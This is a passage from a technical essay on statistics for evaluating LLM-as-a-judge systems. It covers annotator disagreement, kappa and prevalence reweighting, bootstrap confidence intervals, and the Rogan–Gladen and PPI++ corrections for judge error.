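In HelpSteer2, people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by at least two points on 43.5% of responses, formed separated clusters on 28.2%, and included both low and high scores on 24.3%. In MultiPref, where people compared pairs of responses, annotators preferred opposite responses on 45.6% of pairs, and their answers formed separated clusters on 37.2%. When annotators compared the same kind of pairs for harmlessness, they agreed completely on 87.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that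 the rating format did not create the clusters.

Chance could still have created many of them, because HelpSteer2 has only three to five ratings per response. Suppose opinion on every response has a single peak, with 50% of people giving a 2, 20% a 1, 20% a 3, 5% a 0 and 5% a 4. Three random ratings would still differ by at least two points on 42% of responses, and would include both a low score (0 or 1) and a high one (3 or 4) on 28%. On 24% of responses, the ratings would skip at least one grade between two others, which could look like separate clusters.

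These percentages are close to the reported ones, so ordinary scatter explains the HelpSteer2 figures about as well as separate camps of raters do. Better evidence of camps would be clusters that match some characteristic of the raters, as the clusters for "contentment" match their cities, or raters who stay in the same camp across many items.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model that produces many possible scores for each response instead of one. Its helpfulness scores formed clusters for 37.6% of the responses whose human ratings differed by no more than one point, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The model could therefore partly predict from the text where people would disagree, which would be hard if all the disagreement came from random carelessness. But it also produced clusters for more than a third of the responses on which people nearly agreed.

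Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the model did slightly better than a simple baseline on helpfulness and worse on correctness. The baseline predicted the same overall mix of ratings for every response, which makes it the distributional counterpart of chance agreement. For helpfulness, the model's divergence from the human ratings was 0.215, compared with 0.231 for the baseline. For correctness, it was 0.251, compared with 0.224 for the baseline.

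The model beat the baseline on both criteria when measured by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the grades are (0.80 against 1.03 for helpfulness and 0.85 against 1.02 for correctness). Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the grades, so evaluators who compare distributions of graded scores must choose a distance, just as those who use alpha do.

### Careless labels and forced decisions

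Some disagreement is error, and preserving it adds mistakes to a dataset. In HelpSteer2, annotators agreed much more closely about helpfulness after reviewers checked the annotations. Much of the original disagreement probably came from carelessness or misunderstanding, although the reviewers may also have imposed their own reading of the instructions.

Asking the same people to label some items again can help separate these causes. Careless answers will often change, while answers based on firm values should mostly stay the same. Under forced choice, a person torn between two reasonable labels may also switch, which would look like carelessness. With response sets, that person can mark both labels each time.

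Guerdan's repository reports that even hastily collected response sets were reliable enough to rank judges, because raters' mistakes affect only the human side of every comparison. It still recommends attention checks for teams that need to measure a judge's absolute performance. It also suggests that response sets may reduce raters' effort on yes-or-no questions but increase it on questions with many options.

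The cost of more ratings is a stronger objection to distributional measures. Fifty ratings for each of 200 items cost as much as five ratings for each of 2,000. The smaller dataset shows much more precisely how people split on each item, but it contains fewer rare cases, which matter for safety evaluations. A team could collect many ratings for a random subset of items and only a few for the rest.

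A deployed content filter has to show or hide each comment even when people disagree about it, so its developers need a rule for turning a distribution of judgments into a decision. Guerdan and colleagues have the evaluator set a threshold, which is the share of people who must consider "toxic" a reasonable label before a comment counts as toxic. In the earlier example, 60% did, so the filter would hide the comment at a threshold of 50% and show it at 70%. Using a majority label also applies a threshold, but developers may not notice that they have chosen one.

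A threshold on pooled ratings cannot resolve a disagreement like the one over "contentment". If nearly everyone in one city considers a face contented and nearly nobody in the other does, the face gets the same 50% as one that divides both cities evenly. Developers would need to keep separate labels for each city or decide whose judgement the system should follow.

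## How can two evaluations be compared fairly?

Whether the hypothetical judge does better on the preference pairs or the harm labels depends on the question being asked. The table assumes that the judge uses each label as often as the people do, so both flag 10% of the responses as harmful.

| | Preference pairs | Harm labels | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-human agreement | 72% | 90% | How often the judge gives the same label as a person |
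| Judge-human kappa | 0.44 | 0.44 | How much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judge reaches |
| Human-human kappa | 0.40 | 0.67 | How much of it a second person reaches |
| Normalised score | 0.44 / √0.40 = 0.70 | 0.44 / √0.67 = 0.54 | How close the judge comes to the ceiling set by noisy labels |

The judge scores higher on the harm labels by raw agreement, equally on both datasets by kappa, and higher on the preference pairs by the normalised score. Raw agreement is the right measure for estimating how many labels would change if the judge replaced a person, which is 10 in 100 on harm and 28 in 100 on preferences. The normalised scores are more useful for deciding where to improve the judge, and they show more room for improvement on harm. But a normalised score of 0.70 doesn't mean the preference labels are safe to automate, since the judge will still disagree with a person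 on 28% of pairs.

### Putting two datasets on the same footing

Real datasets rarely match this neatly, so an evaluator has to remove the avoidable differences before comparing scores. The first step is to apply one label scheme and one rule for ties and abstentions to both datasets. If one dataset has ratings from 1 to 5 and the other has yes-or-no labels, the evaluator can convert the ratings to yes or no at a cut-off chosen in advance. Rao and Callison-Burch put naming the type of label first among their 11 reporting practices because almost every later choice depends on it.

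The second step is to publish the full table of counts, both for judge against person and for person against person. On 1,000 of the invented harm labels, the judge and a person both flag 50 responses, each flags 50 that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 850. A reader can use those four counts to calculate any of the two-rater coefficients. A reader can also see that the judge catches only half of the responses that the person considers harmful, which can't be seen from the 90% agreement alone.

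The third step, if trusted labels exist, is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity against them. If the only labels available are a person's untrusted ones, these two rates measure the judge's agreement with that person rather than its correctness, and the evaluator should say so.

The fourth step is to reweight both datasets to a common prevalence. Each item's weight is the target share of its label divided by the actual share. For an even split of the harm labels, each response that the person flagged counts 0.50 / 0.10 = 5 times, and every other response counts 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56 times. The judge's accuracy then falls from 90% to 72%, the same as on the preference pairs, so the whole 18-point gap came from the mix of labels. Agreement between two people falls less, from 94% to 83%.

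Kappa stays at 0.44 here because the judge and the person flag the same number of responses. It usually changes, and the change can reverse a comparison. Suppose a team tests one judge on two safety datasets of 1,000 responses each.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 400 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Kappa as measured | 0.43 | 0.65 |
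| Kappa reweighted to 20% harmful | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The judge has higher sensitivity and specificity on dataset A, but its measured kappa is lower there because harm is rare. Reweighting corrects the order. The best target prevalence is the one the team expects when it uses the judge. But dataset A still has only 50 harmful responses, and each now counts four times, so the reweighted kappa is less certain than a kappa from 1,000 responses with 200 harmful ones.

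Reweighting also differs from assuming that raters would agree equally often on a balanced dataset. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who judged 60 eyes "yes" or "no". They agreed on 53, but 52 of those were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. To show the effect of prevalence, the paper splits the 53 agreements almost evenly between "yes" and "no", which raises kappa to 0.77. But there is little evidence that the real examiners could agree on a "no", since they both said "no" to only one of the eight eyes that at least one of them did. The published kappa implies that the same examiner said "yes" in six of the seven disagreements. Reweighting the real counts so that the reference examiner's verdicts split evenly gives a kappa of 0.12 or 0.40, depending on which examiner is the reference.

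The method assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same if prevalence changed, but medical evidence suggests that they often don't. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a statistically significant link between prevalence and at least one of the two in 8 (35%) of the meta-analyses they examined. Specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common.

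*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models one reason sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence. If illness varies by degree and doctors diagnose it above a fixed threshold, a population with less disease also has milder cases, and its people without the disease are healthier. Sensitivity therefore falls and specificity rises. Harm in AI responses often varies by degree too. If both datasets record severity, the evaluator can match the shares of blatant, subtle and harmless responses, not just the overall prevalence of harm.

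The fifth step is to estimate each dataset's ceiling from raters comparable to those who supplied its labels, with the same instructions and the same view of each item. The human-human table needs the same tie rule and reweighting as the judge's table, or the ceiling will apply to a different mix of items.

The last step is to report the judge-human and human-human figures beside the normalised score. A score of 0.80 could come from a kappa of 0.72 under a ceiling of 0.90 or from 0.32 under a ceiling of 0.40, and a team would use those two judges very differently. Readers may also prefer another divisor. For example, Wong and colleagues, who proposed the normalised cross-kappa, suggest that one could divide by the experts' reliability alone when comparing crowdworkers with experts.

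### An interval for 200 items

A normalised score combines two uncertain estimates. The usual way to find its confidence interval is the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it. Suppose two people and the judge label 200 preference pairs, and their results match the percentages in the opening example.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The people agree and the judge matches them | 114 |
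| The people agree and the judge differs | 26 |
| The people disagree | 60 |

The judge matches the average person on 114 pairs plus half of the 60 disputed ones, or 72% of the 200. To calculate the interval, the evaluator draws 200 pairs at random with replacement, keeping all three labels on each pair together. The evaluator then recalculates both kappas and the normalised score, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores run from about 0.55 to 0.86, around the estimate of 0.70.

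Keeping the labels together matters because the judge's kappa and the human-human kappa tend to rise and fall together. A sample that happens to contain more clear-cut pairs raises both. Resampling the labels separately would remove this correlation and give an interval of about 0.52 to 0.91, which is too wide.

The same calculation for 200 harm labels gives an interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.77, if the judge flags half of the responses on which the two people disagree. This interval is wider because each rater flags only 20 responses. The judge's normalised score is 0.15 higher on the preference pairs than on the harm labels, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.41. Samples of 200 are therefore too small to show which dataset the judge handles better. If the estimates stayed the same, the team would need about 600 items from each dataset for the interval to exclude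 zero. It would need about 1,200 from each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The intervals become much worse when people barely agree. With a human-human kappa of 0.10 on 200 balanced pairs, about 8% of the resamples would have a human-human kappa below zero, which has no real square root. Others would have a kappa just above zero, which would produce enormous scores. An evaluator who drops the failed resamples without saying so will report an interval that looks better than it is. When agreement is this low, it is safer to report the two kappas with their own intervals and no ratio.

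In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested several kinds of confidence interval in 81 simulated scenarios. With 200 items, bootstrap intervals that resampled whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals from the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa missed the true value too often, even with 1,000 items.

They also tried Krippendorff's own bootstrap method, which resamples pairs of ratings rather than items and keeps expected disagreement fixed. With 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Hayes and Krippendorff used this kind of resampling for their newspaper ratings, so their reported interval for alpha, 0.71 to 0.81, is probably too narrow.

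The evaluator should resample the largest unit within which errors may be related. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a judge that misreads a response may get several of its criteria wrong. Suppose 200 responses have ten criteria each, and errors on the same response correlate at 0.3. The 2,000 decisions then carry about as much information as 540 independent ones, and an interval calculated as if they were independent will be only about half as wide as it should be. If a dataset has several responses to each prompt, the evaluator should resample prompts.

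A bootstrap over items does not account for the choice of raters. In the data that Wong and colleagues collected, kappa for "contemplation" was far higher in Kuala Lumpur than in Mexico City, but an interval computed from the Mexico City labels would not have revealed this. Measuring how much the ceiling depends on the raters requires labels from a second group.

### Correcting a measured rate for judge error

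Many teams use a judge to compare models, and for them the important figure is the share of responses that the judge labels correct or harmful. A judge's errors distort that share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

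corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The formula comes from the earlier equation for the share of responses that a judge flags, solved for the true rate.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, as in Lee and colleagues' main simulation, and marks 60% of a model's 1,000 answers as correct. The model's corrected accuracy is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 50%. The judge accepts 450 of the 500 correct answers, but also 150 of the 500 wrong ones. With these error rates, the judge overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for any model above 75%.

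To apply the correction, the evaluator must estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and dividing by J magnifies every error in those estimates. If the validation set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 40% to 60%. If people instead labeled a random sample of 200 of the model's answers, the evaluator could estimate the model's accuracy without a judge, with a margin of error of about 7 points instead of 10.

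Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. Write r for the true rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. With a large validation set and an unlimited supply of judge-labeled answers, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance if

J² × r(1 − r) > r × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − r) × Sp(1 − Sp)

In the example, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.15, so the human labels give the better estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to give the better estimate, even at a true rate of 50%. If both are 0.90, the correction is better for true rates between 17% and 83%.

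Rearranging the inequality shows that phi between the judge and the human labels must be above 0.71. When the judge and the people use each label equally often, kappa equals phi, so kappa must also be above 0.71. Unlike the verbal bands, this cut-off for kappa is based on a specific purpose. The cut-off is hard to reach when a label is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a phi of only 0.50, but raising its specificity to 0.99 increases phi to 0.85.

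None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction still removed most of the bias. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, 95–99% of the corrected intervals contained the true rate, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

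### Using the same labels more efficiently

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that another method, PPI++ (a tuned form of prediction-powered inference), makes better use of the same human labels. It starts from the human result and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate on the validation set + λ × (judge's rate on the new data − judge's rate on the validation set)

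The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human labels. In the example of 1,000 answers, the best value is about 0.5. If people mark 48% of the 200 validation answers as correct, and the judge marks 58% of the same 200 and 60% of the new answers as correct, the estimate is 48% + 0.5 × 2% = 49%. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human labels, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the human rate.

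| Method, with 200 human labels | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate, uncorrected | ±3 points, around a figure 10 points too high |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±10 points |
| Human labels alone | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | ±6 points |

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes as the validation set. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1. But the validation set had only 41 to 49 votes per pair of models, and a simple 90% interval from those votes alone would be narrower than either, at about 0.23 to 0.26. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added no precision.

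PPI++ needs a validation set representative of the new data. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the two, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the share of positive labels in the validation set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. The paper's own method, which is more precise when the two sets match, was off by 0.14 when the validation set had 30% or 70% positive labels. A team with an old validation set and a new model may therefore have a reason to accept the Rogan–Gladen correction's wider interval.

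### When the judge's error rates change

Both the correction and reweighting fail if the judge makes errors at different rates on the new data. Suppose the new model writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.60. At a true accuracy of 50%, the judge now marks 65% of answers as correct. Correcting with the old specificity gives (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 58%, which is 8 points too high. A larger validation set from the old model would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

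*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case among the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
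|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's reported rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate validation labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' results with one set of error rates made the estimated difference between them much less accurate than making no correction, and the resulting interval would lead to a confident choice of the wrong model. Using separate error rates avoided that false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead but overestimated its lead. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the reported rates and the shared correction would again lead to a confident choice of the wrong model, with estimated leads of 11.5 and 21.8 points respectively.

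Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't make sharing them safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. Correcting both models with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both accuracy gaps excluded zero.

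If a team knows what changes the judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group of responses separately. For example, the team could estimate the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, use them to correct the result for each group, and average the corrected results in proportion to the new model's mix of lengths. This requires enough human labels in each group, and it can't correct for a difference the team didn't think to measure.
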